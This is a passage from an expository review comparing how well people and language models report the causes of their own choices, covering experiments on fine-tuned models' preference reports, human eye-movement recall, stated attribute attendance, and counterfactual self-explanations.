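A model with no information about itself can still report that a large condo is better than a small one, because many people say so in its training text. Such answers would score well if the model's weights were typical, but not if a computer had drawn them at random, as it did here. To check, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences. Their answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The use of fresh conversations rules out another explanation, that the models worked out the weights from their earlier choices, as the human observers did.

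Plunkett and colleagues then trained each model to report its weights by showing it the correct ones for half of the characters. They tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never learned and had to imagine, such as Jean Valjean's taste in cereal. For these characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is less convincing evidence of self-knowledge, because the weights were no longer random. General ideas about Jean Valjean could produce both the choice and the report, and training might only have taught the models to express those ideas on the right scale.

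### Is it reading its own process or a stored description?

None of this shows that the models observe themselves choosing. Plunkett and colleagues say that fine-tuning the models to use the weights may, as a side effect, have taught them to describe the weights. After 50 examples in which Macbeth takes the smaller condo, a model might store something like "Macbeth likes small condos" and repeat it when asked. People have stored descriptions too; a man who thinks of himself as a bargain hunter can say that price matters to him without recalling any purchases, and he may well be right.

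The experiment doesn't settle whether the models had privileged access either. The original models were a less informed comparison because they had not been given Macbeth's choices. An observer with the same 50 examples could probably have inferred much about how much each factor weighed.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that accurate reports can appear much later in training than accurate choices, which suggests that a correct description does not come automatically with learning to choose. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models. After 1,000 training steps, the choices of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, already matched the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own fitted weights at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reports.

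That 0.83 is a favourable case, because the researchers tried 15 training set-ups and kept the one with the best average of choice accuracy and report accuracy. A model can evidently learn a set of preferences thoroughly without becoming able to describe them. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose about as well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with what they did, and nobody has explained why. With Google's Gemma 4, some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version made good choices and had report scores of 0.8 or more, while every other run with good choices had a report score of 0.3 or less.

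### What accurate reporters look like inside

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for an internal difference between models that report accurately and models that don't. They distinguish a report that is merely correct from one that is correct *because of* the process it describes. A model could have learned to make choices in one part of its network and to describe them in another, and its descriptions would then be correct without depending on how it chose.

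The researchers removed the newly trained parts of the 32-billion-parameter model one layer at a time. They found that preferences were in place five or six layers earlier in the version with accurate reports than in the version with inaccurate ones. They then took a 14-billion-parameter model whose reports were poor and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate than when all the layers were trained. Training only the later layers didn't help. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference is available before the layers that put it into words.

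They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data and chose well, but only the one that started from the late version of the large model reported accurately. The other started from the early version. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every newly trained part contributed to its choices and to its reports, and measured how similar the two patterns were. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their behaviour.

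This is better evidence that a report comes from the same source as the choice than a high correlation is. But all the accurate models started from more thoroughly trained versions, so the extra training might explain some of the difference. When the researchers compared 100 characters within one version of the model, the link between similarity and accurate reporting was weak, at 0.20, and the uncertainty range nearly included zero. The scores of the two groups also overlap, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy.

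Even if a model's choice and its report share a source, that source may be a stored description. If "Macbeth likes small condos" is stored in the network and drives both, the report is accurate because it draws on what drove the choice, but the model still hasn't observed itself choosing.

### Naming the factor that mattered most

The models in these experiments had artificial preferences, but Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested models as their developers had released them. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software systems, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes such as efficacy and safety. In the same short answer, they said which attribute had mattered most. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

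Weights fitted to each model's choices on 400 problems correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on 100 new ones, so the models were choosing fairly systematically. But the attribute the model named had the largest fitted effect in only 61.0% of cases.

That figure needs adjusting in both directions. In about a fifth of cases the fitted weights predicted the wrong option, and the attribute they picked out then favoured the option the model had rejected, so a sensible report could hardly match it. If all the matches came from the correctly predicted choices, agreement on those was about 76%. But the baseline is also high. An outsider who knew only which option the model had chosen, and named one of that option's advantages at random, would often have only one or two to pick from. If the ratings were drawn evenly, the outsider would be right roughly 60% of the time.

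Many of the mismatches were also near-ties, in which two attributes had contributed almost equally. Freedman and Toni checked this using the option the model had actually chosen. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two attributes, the model's report did not match the fitted weights 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter with the largest gap. Some of the remaining mismatches do look like real errors. In three of the test settings, the researchers deleted each attribute in turn in the 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the fitted one. Deleting the fitted attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, and deleting the named one changed it in 36%.

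When the researchers replaced one of the drug attributes with an irrelevant one (the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border), the models named it in no more than 0.3% of cases, though common sense would be enough to rule it out. The researchers also asked the same model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The top score matched the fitted attribute 61.3% of the time, so reporting at the moment of choice gave no overall advantage.

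### Why the scores don't form a league table

Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models' correlations are similar to the highest found in people, which they give as about 0.80, though one human experiment reached 0.86. The model and human correlations are close, but they measure rather different things.

| Study | Who reported | Factors | Choices used to fit the weights | Correlation taken across | Score |
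|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | People | 9 | 100 | One person's attributes, then averaged | 0.57 to 0.86 |
| Cash and Oppenheimer | People | 6 | 14 | All the people, one attribute at a time | 0.39 to 0.54 |
| Plunkett and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 50 | All characters and attributes together | 0.50 and 0.54, then about 0.75 |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 5 | 16 | One character's attributes, then averaged | 0.83 |

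The column showing what each correlation is taken across matters because that choice can change the result. Suppose nearly all home buyers care most about the commute and least about the size of the plot. A buyer who reports this standard order will get a high correlation across her own attributes, even if she knows nothing about herself in particular. But if we compare people on one attribute, such as the commute, the correlation disappears, because everyone gives the same report and the reports can't track who cares slightly more or less. Knowing what people in general want therefore raises scores on Morris and colleagues' measure but has almost no effect on Cash and Oppenheimer's.

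Common sense also helped people more than the fine-tuned models, so the models had the harder task in that respect. People reported preferences they already had, many of which a stranger could guess, whereas the models had to report weights that were deliberately made impossible to guess.

The models' task was easier in other respects. They scored about 0.75 after seeing 50 correct answers for other characters, while the people received no coaching. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports for each character and Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24, which smooths out errors, while each person gave only one set of answers. But people had just made the choices they were describing and could remember some of them. The models could not, because they gave their reports in fresh conversations.

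Because weights can be negative, a report can also correlate well with them just by getting their directions right. If weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, a report that gives only the correct direction for each attribute correlates with them at about 0.87. A model that could report only directions, such as that Macbeth likes small condos and dislikes noise, could therefore beat every model score in the table. Getting 81% of the directions right would be enough for a correlation of 0.54, and 93% would be enough for 0.75. The correlations alone therefore don't show that the models could report how *much* each factor weighed.

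It isn't clear which people the models should be compared with. A person choosing a home knows her own tastes from a lifetime of living in homes, whereas the model learned Macbeth's tastes from 50 examples of his choices. Its position is closer to that of the paid observers, who saw 100 of a stranger's choices and scored about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films.

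## Do people know where they looked?

A man in Morris and colleagues' experiments could say how much traffic had mattered in his choice of home. He could also have said that he hardly looked at the traffic ratings, a focus report that could be checked against a recording of his eye movements. Nisbett and Wilson assumed that people know what they are attending to, so they gave no error rate for such reports. Vision researchers have since measured something close to one, and people do much worse than Nisbett and Wilson assumed. How much worse depends partly on whether a record of where people looked is a fair test of what they attended to.

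### Recording a look

When people look at a picture, their eyes pause on one spot for a fraction of a second (a *fixation*), then jump to another (a *saccade*). People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they need several fixations a second to take in a page or a scene.

*Testing the validity of the attention control video* used a typical eye tracker. It had an infrared-sensitive camera and calculated the direction of gaze from the position of the pupil and a reflection on the front of the eye. It was accurate to about half a degree, or 6 millimetres on a screen 70 centimetres away, which is enough to tell which coat a shopper looked at but perhaps not which button.

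Researchers have asked people to click on the places they looked, to pick out their own gaze path from a pair, or to say whether they looked directly at a particular object. Someone who remembers nothing about her eye movements can do fairly well at any of these tasks by guessing sensibly.

### Clicking on the places

Marti, Bayet and Dehaene (2015), in *Subjective report of eye fixations during serial search*, asked people to find a red T among green Ts, green Ls and red Ls. Each display had 4, 12 or 20 letters, and half the displays had no red T. After people pressed a button to say whether it was there, the same letters reappeared, and they were asked to click every place they had looked. Lines joined the clicks, and people could erase them and start again. The analysis covered eleven people.

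These conditions favoured accurate reports. According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, people can report what is still in short-term memory, and here they reported immediately on a deliberate, step-by-step task, knowing the question was coming.

The researchers counted a fixation as reported if the nearest click was within a certain distance. They set this distance separately for each person, and it averaged 3.65 degrees, about four times the height of a letter. One click could count for several fixations. By this rather generous standard, people reported 55% of their fixations.

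The researchers showed each display twice, at least five trials apart, without telling the participants. People searched the same letters a little differently each time, so the researchers could compare the clicks from one search with the eye movements from the other.

| Clicks compared with fixations from | Fixations matched | Correlation between the order of clicks and of fixations |
|---|---|---|
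| The same search | 55% | 0.63 |
| The other search of the same letters | 53% | 0.11 |
| A random search with the same number of letters | 22% | not reported |

The clicks matched the other search almost as well as the one they were supposed to describe, and the two-point difference is well within the margin of error. So the 55% is no evidence that people remembered where they had looked in a particular search. A person could have clicked on red letters because she knew she usually checked them, and about 81% of the clicks did land on red letters.

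The order of the clicks is much better evidence. In the trials with three to seven matched fixations, about a third of the total, Marti and colleagues checked whether people had clicked on the places in the order they had looked at them. The correlation was 0.63, but it fell to 0.11 when the researchers compared the clicks with the same person's other search of the same letters. The letters and the person's habits were the same in both searches, so people must have remembered something about the particular search.

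When the researchers compared the two searches of the same letters and controlled for the difference in time, the number of clicks still predicted the number of fixations. So people weren't just judging by how long they had taken and adding clicks when they noticed they had been slow.

An outside observer who saw the letters and knew how people usually search them could presumably match about half of the fixations too, but she couldn't get the order right, because it changed from one occasion to the next. Knowing the order therefore looks like privileged access, although it may be access to a plan. A person who remembers deciding to start at the top left and work round could reproduce the order without remembering any eye movements.

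Clarke, Mahon and colleagues raise this objection in *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements* (2017). They add that people who know they will have to report may search in a way that is easier to remember. Marti and colleagues had checked for this by including blocks with no reports. When people had to report, they took 145 milliseconds longer to search and looked at red letters slightly more often, but their eye movements were otherwise similar. Clarke and colleagues reply that a small change of strategy would be hard to detect. Even if they are right, the reports of order were accurate, though there is reason to doubt that people would do as well after looking at something in the ordinary way.

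People forgot more of their fixations when they had more to remember, missing 42% in searches with one to three fixations and 55% in searches with seven or more. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though, because they sometimes missed a fixation even when it was the only one.

The missed fixations also tended to land further from any letter than the others did, showed no preference for red, and came between sharper changes of direction. The clicks were closer to the letters than the eyes had been (1.3 degrees away, compared with 2.5). People seem to have been reporting which letter they had meant to check. Their eyes often stopped short of it, presumably because they were near enough to read it.

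### Reported looks that never happened

About 31% of the clicks didn't match any fixation, so the reports had a precision of about 0.69. Their recall was 0.55.

Some of the unmatched clicks may be correct reports of attention that the eye tracker can't detect. *Covert attention* means attending to a place without moving the eyes there, as when a driver watches the car in front while keeping track of a cyclist at the edge of her view. A person who checked one letter by looking at it and the next from the corner of her eye might well click on both.

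Marti and colleagues used search times to test whether the unmatched clicks reflected real shifts of attention. Each correctly reported fixation added about 204 milliseconds to a search, and each unmatched click added about 137. A look that someone made up afterwards shouldn't have slowed the search at all. But people who noticed they had been slow might have padded their reports, so the researchers also examined the real fixations just before and after each unmatched click. These lasted 206 milliseconds on average, compared with 182 for other correctly reported fixations. We would expect this difference if the eyes had stayed still while attention moved elsewhere. Someone padding a report would have no reason to place invented looks next to longer fixations.

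In 1997, Gregory Zelinsky and colleagues ran a search task in which people hardly ever moved their eyes. According to Marti and colleagues, the searchers still reported a "strong subjective impression of moving their eyes".

The evidence doesn't show that covert shifts of attention explain all of the unmatched clicks. If each click reflected 137 milliseconds of covert searching, split equally between the fixations before and after it, those fixations should have been nearly 70 milliseconds longer than usual. They were only 24 milliseconds longer. This rough calculation is consistent with the researchers' view that some of the clicks reflected covert shifts and others may have been mistakes.

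### Picking out your own path

Recognising something is usually easier than reproducing it, so people might do better if they only had to pick out their own eye movements. Foulsham and Kingstone (2013), in *Where have eye been?*, showed students 48 photographs for 2.5 seconds each and asked them to remember the pictures. In a surprise test about ten minutes later, the students saw two copies of each photograph, each with dots marking five fixations, and had to say which dots were theirs.

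The students did best when the other dots were placed at random. This was fairly easy because people tend to look at objects and towards the middle of a picture, while random dots can land on empty sky. They did slightly worse when the other dots were their own fixations from a different photograph. In the hardest version, the other dots came from another person looking at the same photograph, and students chose correctly about 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Someone who recognised their own dots on one photograph in ten and guessed on the rest would score the same. Many students thought they were guessing. With only 15 students, the result was just barely statistically significant.

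Foulsham and Kingstone point out that a student could achieve even this small success without remembering where they looked. The student might reason, "I remember a refrigerator, and so I must have looked at it".

Clarke and colleagues tried to find out what people were relying on when they picked out their own gaze paths. They used crowded cartoon scenes from the *Where's Wally?* books and told people over headphones what to find. In one scene, some people had to find a sphinx and others a man holding a red vase next to the sphinx. The researchers varied the wording, so that a person looking for the man might hear about the sphinx first, last or not at all. After 28 scenes, each person saw her own gaze path and the previous participant's on every scene, one in red and one in blue, and chose the one she thought was hers.

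When the other person had been looking for something else, people chose correctly 77%, 64% or 66% of the time, depending on the instructions. When both had been looking for the same thing, their choices didn't differ reliably from chance, however the instructions were worded.

People may simply have remembered what they had been looking for. If you were looking for the sphinx, the path that ends at the sphinx is probably yours. Two people with different targets also take less similar paths, which makes the choice easier for anyone who remembers their own path. But Clarke and colleagues found many cases in which people chose the wrong path even though the two were plainly different.

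A person's goal is a big help in working out where she looked, because it largely determines where her eyes go. *The intersection between the oculomotor and hippocampal memory systems* describes a demonstration by the Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus, who showed people the painting *An Unexpected Visitor*. People looked at the furnishings and wall hangings when he asked how wealthy the family was, and at the faces when he asked how old everyone was. Someone who remembers the question about ages can therefore pick out a path that goes from face to face without remembering any eye movements.

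A stranger who knew the question could do that too, at least sometimes, though the evidence is mixed. In one experiment by Zelinsky and colleagues, observers could make sense of the gaze of people searching for a teddy bear or a butterfly. In a study by Michelle Greene and colleagues, observers couldn't tell from a still picture of someone's gaze what the person had been asked to do. Remembering your own goal is a kind of self-knowledge that Nisbett and Wilson accepted people have, but it is different from knowing where you looked.

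The two papers may well have found the same tiny effect, although Foulsham and Kingstone's subtitle, "Observers can recognise their own fixations", contradicts the other paper's title. Clarke and colleagues' scores for each pair of instructions are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so a true rate of 55% would have looked like chance. An appendix gives estimates from a statistical model for the ten combinations in which both people sought the same thing. Nine of the ten are slightly above chance, and converted into percentages they average about 56%.

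### Instant replay

Ten minutes is a long time to remember an eye movement, so Clarke and colleagues also ran an experiment with almost no delay. People moved their eyes from the centre of a blank screen to a single cross. Half a second later, they watched a dot retrace either their own eye movement or someone else's, in real time, and said whether it was theirs. On half of the trials, the cross jumped while their eyes were moving, which often forced a second, corrective movement. This should have made some movements easier to recognise.

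The 28 people were right 52% of the time on average. Five did better than chance, with the best scoring 70%, and three did worse. They tended to say a movement was theirs if it went straight to the cross or fell a little short, and not theirs if it overshot and had to come back, regardless of whose it was. This was a sensible way to guess, because they didn't overshoot very often.

This experiment is weaker evidence against self-report than it seems, because two people who move their eyes to the same cross make nearly the same movement. Even someone who remembered exactly where they looked might not be able to pick out their own replay. The corrections help with this, but the paper doesn't estimate how well someone with a perfect memory would have done.

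The disagreement matters because some researchers show people a replay of their gaze and ask them to explain what they were thinking. Foulsham and Kingstone say their results give this method some support, but Clarke and colleagues say theirs seriously undermine the assumption that people can give accurate reports by viewing their own scan patterns. The choice blindness experiments are another reason for caution. If people can't tell their own replay from a stranger's, they could presumably give a fluent account of either, but neither gaze paper tested that.

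### "I remember it, so I looked at it"

Clarke and colleagues ran an experiment on the refrigerator problem. They showed people photographs for three seconds each and asked them to name about five objects they remembered. On half of the trials, they then asked whether the person had looked directly at a particular object.

People said they had looked at an object about 14% of the time when they had neither named it nor looked at it, 33% when they had looked at it but not named it, and 63% when they had named it without looking at it. Naming an object was therefore a better predictor of people saying they had looked at it than looking at it was.

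People's accuracy in reporting what they had looked at depended on whether they had also named the object. They correctly said they had looked at 88% of the objects they had looked at and named, but only 24% of those they had looked at and not named (medians across people). An experiment that asked only about memorable objects would have made people seem very good at knowing where they had looked.

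People remember more of what they look at, so someone who remembers the laptop in a photograph can reasonably infer that they probably looked at it. In a 2002 experiment, Irwin and Zelinsky showed people seven objects, let them make a limited number of fixations, and then asked which object had been in a particular place. People were about 90% accurate for the last object they had looked at, about 80% for the two before that, and about 65% for earlier ones. They did worse on objects they hadn't looked at.

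The inference accounts for most of people's performance. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the typical person was only 3.8 percentage points more accurate than if she had said yes to exactly the objects she had named. About a quarter of people would have been more accurate if they had followed that rule, and even more would have been more accurate if they had answered yes every time.

Looking raised the rate of yes answers from 14% to 33% even for objects that nobody had named. The increase could come from a faint memory of looking, or from objects that people remembered but didn't mention because they had already named five.

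### Where would somebody else have looked?

Guesses about other people are a useful baseline here, as they were for causes and attribute weights. *You think you know where you looked?* (Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe, 2016) tested how well people recalled their own eye movements after searching a scene or watching it for a change. According to *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness* (Mahon, Clarke and Hunt, 2018), their recall was no better than a baseline of where they thought *other* people would look. People's reports about their own eyes contained little that they couldn't have got from a general idea of how people look at scenes, the same pattern Nisbett and Wilson reported for causes.

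Kok, Aizenman and colleagues (2017), in *Even if I showed you where you looked*, tried to make the task easier. Seventeen people searched *Where's Waldo?* scenes for three seconds at a time. On a third of the trials, they clicked on twelve places where they thought they had just looked. The researchers drew circles around the clicks and the real fixations and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was 26%, compared with 21% for chance and a ceiling of 66%.

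In half of the trials, a bright spotlight 7.5 degrees across followed the person's gaze while the rest of the scene stayed dim. With the spotlight, the overlap rose to 28%.

The screen showed people where they were looking, and they still couldn't recall it a moment later, so that small gain suggests the trouble isn't simply a lack of information about where the eyes are. The demand for twelve clicks may have lowered their scores, though, since a person who remembered four places had to guess the other eight. Marti and colleagues let people click as often as they liked.

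The 26% and the 55% are on different scales, because one measures the overlap of circles and the other counts matches within a limit. They therefore don't show that people are half as good at recalling looks at a cartoon as looks at letters. There is no standard way to compare gaze paths. Laborde, Roques and colleagues (2026) review the many competing methods in *Vision toolkit part 3. Scanpaths and derived representations for gaze behavior characterization* and call the field methodologically fragmented. In both experiments, a sensible guess was enough to get most of the human score for reporting *places*. Neither Kok and colleagues' overlap measure nor a yes-or-no question about an object would detect the knowledge of order that Marti and colleagues found.

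### Failing to notice a mistake

People may not notice where they looked, even when their eyes go somewhere they shouldn't. A new object that suddenly appears on a screen tends to attract the eyes while people are trying to look at something else. In a 1998 experiment by Jan Theeuwes and colleagues, participants' eyes went to the new object on 30% to 40% of the trials that had one. When the researchers asked afterwards, no participant thought that the new objects had affected their eye movements.

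Those people answered one question at the end of the session, so they may have forgotten. Mahon and colleagues asked after every trial. Six orange circles appeared, then five turned red, and the person had to look straight at the one that stayed orange. On half of the trials, an extra red circle appeared as the others turned red. In the first experiment, people's eyes landed on the extra circle in about half of those trials.

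People reported only about a quarter of their errors, though this varied a lot from person to person, and the median in the first experiment was 40%. When they reported an error, they were right about 90% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test knowing what it was for, and they were also largely unaware of their errors.

In other experiments, people noticed more of their errors. Mahon and colleagues and the earlier paper by Clarke and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which people had to look away from a target. Participants noticed about half of the times they looked towards it first. In a 2008 experiment in which new objects suddenly appeared, people reported about two thirds of their errors. However, they looked at the new object on only 16% of trials, and rare mistakes may be easier to notice.

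Longer looks were also easier to notice. Lingering may have helped people notice an error, or it may have been a result of noticing. People may again have been inferring, since someone who remembers an extra circle might conclude that she must have looked at it.

Newer studies haven't shown people to be any better at knowing where they looked. *In pursuit of saccade awareness* (2026) examined the small jumps that the eyes make to catch up with a moving object. People had some control over these jumps but little awareness of them in any of the experiments. In *Follow the Dot*, Chua and Kosovicheva (2024) tested whether people have knowledge of their gaze that they can't put into words. Participants had to follow a dot with their eyes as it replayed either their own gaze or someone else's, even though it was invisible half of the time. They weren't significantly better at following their own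 gaze, but with seven participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage.

### Does gaze show what people attended to?

These reports are mostly poor accounts of where someone's eyes went, which an eye tracker records correctly. But the eye tracker can be wrong about what the person was attending to.

*35+ years of the additional singleton task* (2026), a review of experiments on distraction, argues that an eye movement to a place is strong evidence that attention went there, but that the absence of one is no evidence that attention didn't. Something can attract attention and lose it again before the eyes have time to move. The review cites recordings from the brains of macaque monkeys as evidence that eye movements don't always show where attention went.

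People can also look straight at something without registering it. Many viewers who are busy counting passes in a well-known film of a ball game never notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Daniel Memmert tracked viewers' eyes in 2006 and found that they looked at the gorilla for a significant amount of time, and that looking at it made no difference to whether they recognised it. For some of these viewers, "I never saw a gorilla" would be false if checked against the eye-tracking data, though it was true as a report of what they had taken in.

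Some of the errors in this section may be errors about where people's eyes went rather than what they attended to. A person who named a laptop without looking at it must have seen it from the corner of her eye (or guessed that there would be one). She was wrong to say she had looked directly at it, but she may well have attended to it. The same goes for some of Marti and colleagues' unmatched clicks, so their 31% is probably too high an error rate for reports of attention.

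Mahon and colleagues' second experiment counts against the possibility that people were reporting their attention accurately and researchers had been checking the wrong thing. The display had one letter C inside the orange circle and another inside the distracting red one, each facing either forwards or backwards. People had to say which way the C in the orange circle faced. They took 25 milliseconds longer when the other C faced the opposite way, which suggests that they had attended to the distractor.

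The researchers then compared trials in which people had noticed looking at the distractor with trials in which they hadn't. If people notice a look only when attention goes with it, the distracting C should have slowed them less when they didn't notice the look. But the slowing differed by only 4 milliseconds. So people's eyes, and apparently their attention, went to the distractor, yet they still said they had looked straight at the target.

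This evidence isn't conclusive. The researchers didn't test a C anywhere else on the screen, so people may have been attending loosely to the whole display. They also asked people about their eyes, and someone might have been aware of the distractor without knowing that she had looked at it. But the evidence does weaken an argument by Clarke and colleagues, who took people's ignorance of their eye movements as a sign that people don't attend to the target of every movement. That argument assumes that people can report what they attend to.

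Better ground truth for attention is hard to get. A delay of 25 milliseconds shows up only as an average over a great many trials, so it can't reveal where one person's attention went on one occasion, which is what a focus report describes. Gaze can be recorded at every moment of every trial, which is a good reason to keep using it for questions about where people looked.

A language model's attention weights have a similar weakness when used as ground truth, since the marker at the start of a prompt can get most of the weight and contribute almost nothing. The human scores for gaze are therefore most comparable with a model's reports of where its attention weights went. They are a poor standard for a model's report of which sentence changed its answer, because people can know where they looked without knowing what difference it made. Experiments that ask people which information they used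 provide closer human evidence for such reports, as do consumer studies of information that people say they ignored.

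## Do people and models know which information they used?

When a model reports which sentence of a rental contract decided its answer, everything it could have used was in the prompt, and the report is about which parts affected the answer. In the closest human equivalent, which comes from economics, people choose many times among options described by a few attributes, and researchers ask them which attributes they ignored.

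### Attributes that people say they ignored

Economists use these *choice experiments* to estimate what people would pay for a feature such as a label that says where meat comes from. They fit attribute weights to the choices, then divide the label's weight by the price's weight. Suppose the label adds 0.6 to the value of a pack of mince and each extra pound on the price takes away 0.3. Shoppers would then pay 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = £2 extra for the label. But if many of them never considered the price, its fitted weight might be only 0.03, and the estimate would be £20.

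Researchers therefore have a practical reason to find out what people ignored, and some of them check people's answers with an eye tracker. Balcombe, Fraser and colleagues did this with food labels in *Examining the Relationship Between Visual Attention and Stated Preferences* (2017). They count a person as having visually attended to an attribute only if she looked at it for every option on the card, since otherwise she couldn't have compared the options on that attribute. This definition is rather strict. A shopper who sees that the first pack is imported and immediately takes the other one has used the country label, but she doesn't meet the definition if she never looked at the label on the second pack.

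People's reports match the eye-tracking record only loosely. The earlier *Visual Attention and Attribute Attendance in Multi-Attribute Choice Experiments* (Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley, 2015) found that the attributes people said they had attended to differed considerably from the ones they had looked at. Most people looked at most attributes most of the time, and only a minority consistently skipped any, so people had presumably looked at some of the attributes they said they had ignored. The 2017 experiment found a statistically significant but fairly weak link between stated and visual attendance.

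People's statements about what they ignored fit their choices better than they fit the eye-tracking data. If "I ignored the price" is true, price should have little or no weight in that person's choices. In the 2015 study, Balcombe and colleagues included both the statements and the eye-tracking data in the model that estimated people's preferences. They used the choices to estimate how much less weight an attribute had when a person didn't look at it, from no reduction to a weight of zero. The statements and the eye-tracking data each added information that the other lacked, so the statements were informative about how people chose even though they often disagreed with the eye tracker. This result is for the whole sample and doesn't show how often one person's "I ignored it" was true.

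### Why looking and using come apart

A person can look at something without using it, or use something she hardly looked at. The table gives an example of each combination for a shopper choosing soup.

| | It affected her choice | It did not affect her choice |
|---|---|---|
| **She looked at it for a while** | She reads the salt content of two soups and takes the one with less. | She reads where each soup was made and doesn't care. |
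| **She glimpsed it or never looked** | She catches sight of the word "nuts" and puts the soup back. | She never turns the tin round to read the recipe. |

If the shopper says she ignored where the soup was made, she is right that she didn't use that information, even though an eye tracker will show that she looked at it. She is also right if she says the nuts decided her choice, although the eye tracker may show that she barely looked at that ingredient.

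She may also care about something that can't affect a particular choice. If both soups contain the same amount of salt, she has to look at both labels to find that out, but salt then doesn't affect which one she takes. If she said that salt mattered to her, that would be true of her shopping in general but not of this choice.

Looking at an attribute for a long time doesn't show that someone values it, because some people look at everything for longer, as Balcombe and colleagues point out. In the 2017 experiment, people who looked at an attribute for longer were willing to pay more for it, but the relationship was weak. The 2015 experiment found no compelling evidence that valuable attributes got more attention. People also spent less time on each attribute as the 2017 experiment went on, presumably because they had become quicker at the task or bored with it.

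Fitted weights are therefore better ground truth than gaze for checking a report about which information was used. However, they can show that country of origin rarely mattered to someone, but not whether it mattered in a particular decision.

### Nutrition labels

Shoppers often say they read nutrition labels, and eye tracking can test whether they exaggerate. In *Location, location, location*, Graham and Jeffery (2011) had 203 adults do simulated grocery shopping in front of an eye tracker and then fill in a questionnaire. People reported looking at the parts of nutrition labels more than the eye tracker showed.

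Time's *Study*, a magazine article on the research, reports that 33% of the participants said they almost always looked at calories, while eye tracking showed that 9% did.

But the questionnaire asked about people's usual shopping, and the eye tracker recorded them in a very different setting. A companion paper, Graham and Jeffery's (2011) *Predictors of nutrition label viewing during food purchase decision making*, seems to describe the same session. Participants rested their chins on a support and clicked to say whether they would buy each of 64 foods. They looked least at the labels of fruit and vegetables. Someone who always checks the calories on a new breakfast cereal could reasonably skip them on frozen peas that she isn't really going to buy.

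The companion paper also makes the exaggeration look milder. A part of the label counted as viewed if the person looked at it for at least 50 milliseconds, roughly the minimum needed to read it. On the average label, 61% of healthy-weight participants and 82% of obese participants looked at the calories. So most of them checked calories much of the time, and the people who overstated it may have reported "often" as "almost always". Because that is an error about a habit, the 33% and 9% shouldn't be used as error rates for reports about a particular decision.

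Participants also looked longer at the labels of foods they decided to buy. Graham and Jeffery had predicted this because a shopper can reject a food for its price or picture before she gets to the label, whereas a food she buys has passed every check. The longer look could therefore be a result of her interest in the food and have no effect on her decision.

### Things people noticed on a web page

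Web designers often ask people whether they noticed a particular button or advertisement. Albert and Tedesco (2010), in *Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking*, tested whether the answers can be trusted. They showed 80 people the home pages of 20 popular websites for seven seconds each, and tracked the eyes of half of them. After each viewing, they showed the page again with two areas outlined in red. Half of the people said whether they had definitely noticed each area, definitely not noticed it, or weren't sure. The others rated how long they had looked at each area.

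The researchers scored an answer as wrong if someone said they had "definitely noticed" an area they never looked at, or had "definitely not noticed" one they looked at for more than half a second. They did not score unsure answers or borderline looking times.

| Answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely noticed | 28.2% | 10.2% |
| Definitely did not notice | 27.0% | 4.8% |

The percentages are shares of all answers, so about 30% were unscored. Of the answers that could be scored, 79% were right. The people who rated how long they had looked did worse, at 66%.

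When people said they had definitely noticed an area of a website, roughly a fifth of the time they had never looked at it. A designer needs this rate to judge how far to trust such an answer. Albert and Tedesco conclude that designers can be confident in these answers because people wrongly claimed to have noticed something only about 10% of the time. That figure is lower because it is a share of all answers, and only about half of them were "I definitely noticed it". Some of the claims about areas people hadn't looked at may still have been true, because people can notice a large picture from the corner of their eye, and they may have known the websites already.

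To check for false memories, the researchers secretly replaced seven of the outlined elements with ones that had not been on the page. People said they had definitely noticed these in 27% of cases, compared with just under half for the genuine ones. The 27% mixes invented memories with correct reports of looking at the right place, because the researchers asked whether people had noticed the *highlighted area*. Someone who had looked there and seen the original element could truthfully say yes.

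Even a perfect score on this test would show only that people know what they noticed. The participants made no choices, so the test couldn't show whether people know what influences their choices.

### Asking a model to change what mattered

Researchers can more directly test a model's report of what it used by having the model change the text and checking whether its answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) did this in three steps with ten Llama and Qwen models released in 2024. In separate tasks, the models judged whether a film review was positive or negative and whether one statement followed from another.

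1. The model classifies a text, for example a review as negative.
2. It makes the smallest edit that it expects to reverse its classification.
3. It classifies the edited text, and the edit succeeds if the classification has changed.

In one version, the model first had to list the words that had caused its answer, and could then change only those words. The edit therefore tests the model's report of its focus. In the paper's example, a review calls a film dull and predictable and says it failed to engage the audience. The model lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage", and rewrites the review as praise.

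Success rates ranged from 3% to 96.5%, depending mostly on model size. Averaged across instructions, the smallest Llama model reversed its verdict on 4% of film reviews and the largest on 89%. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

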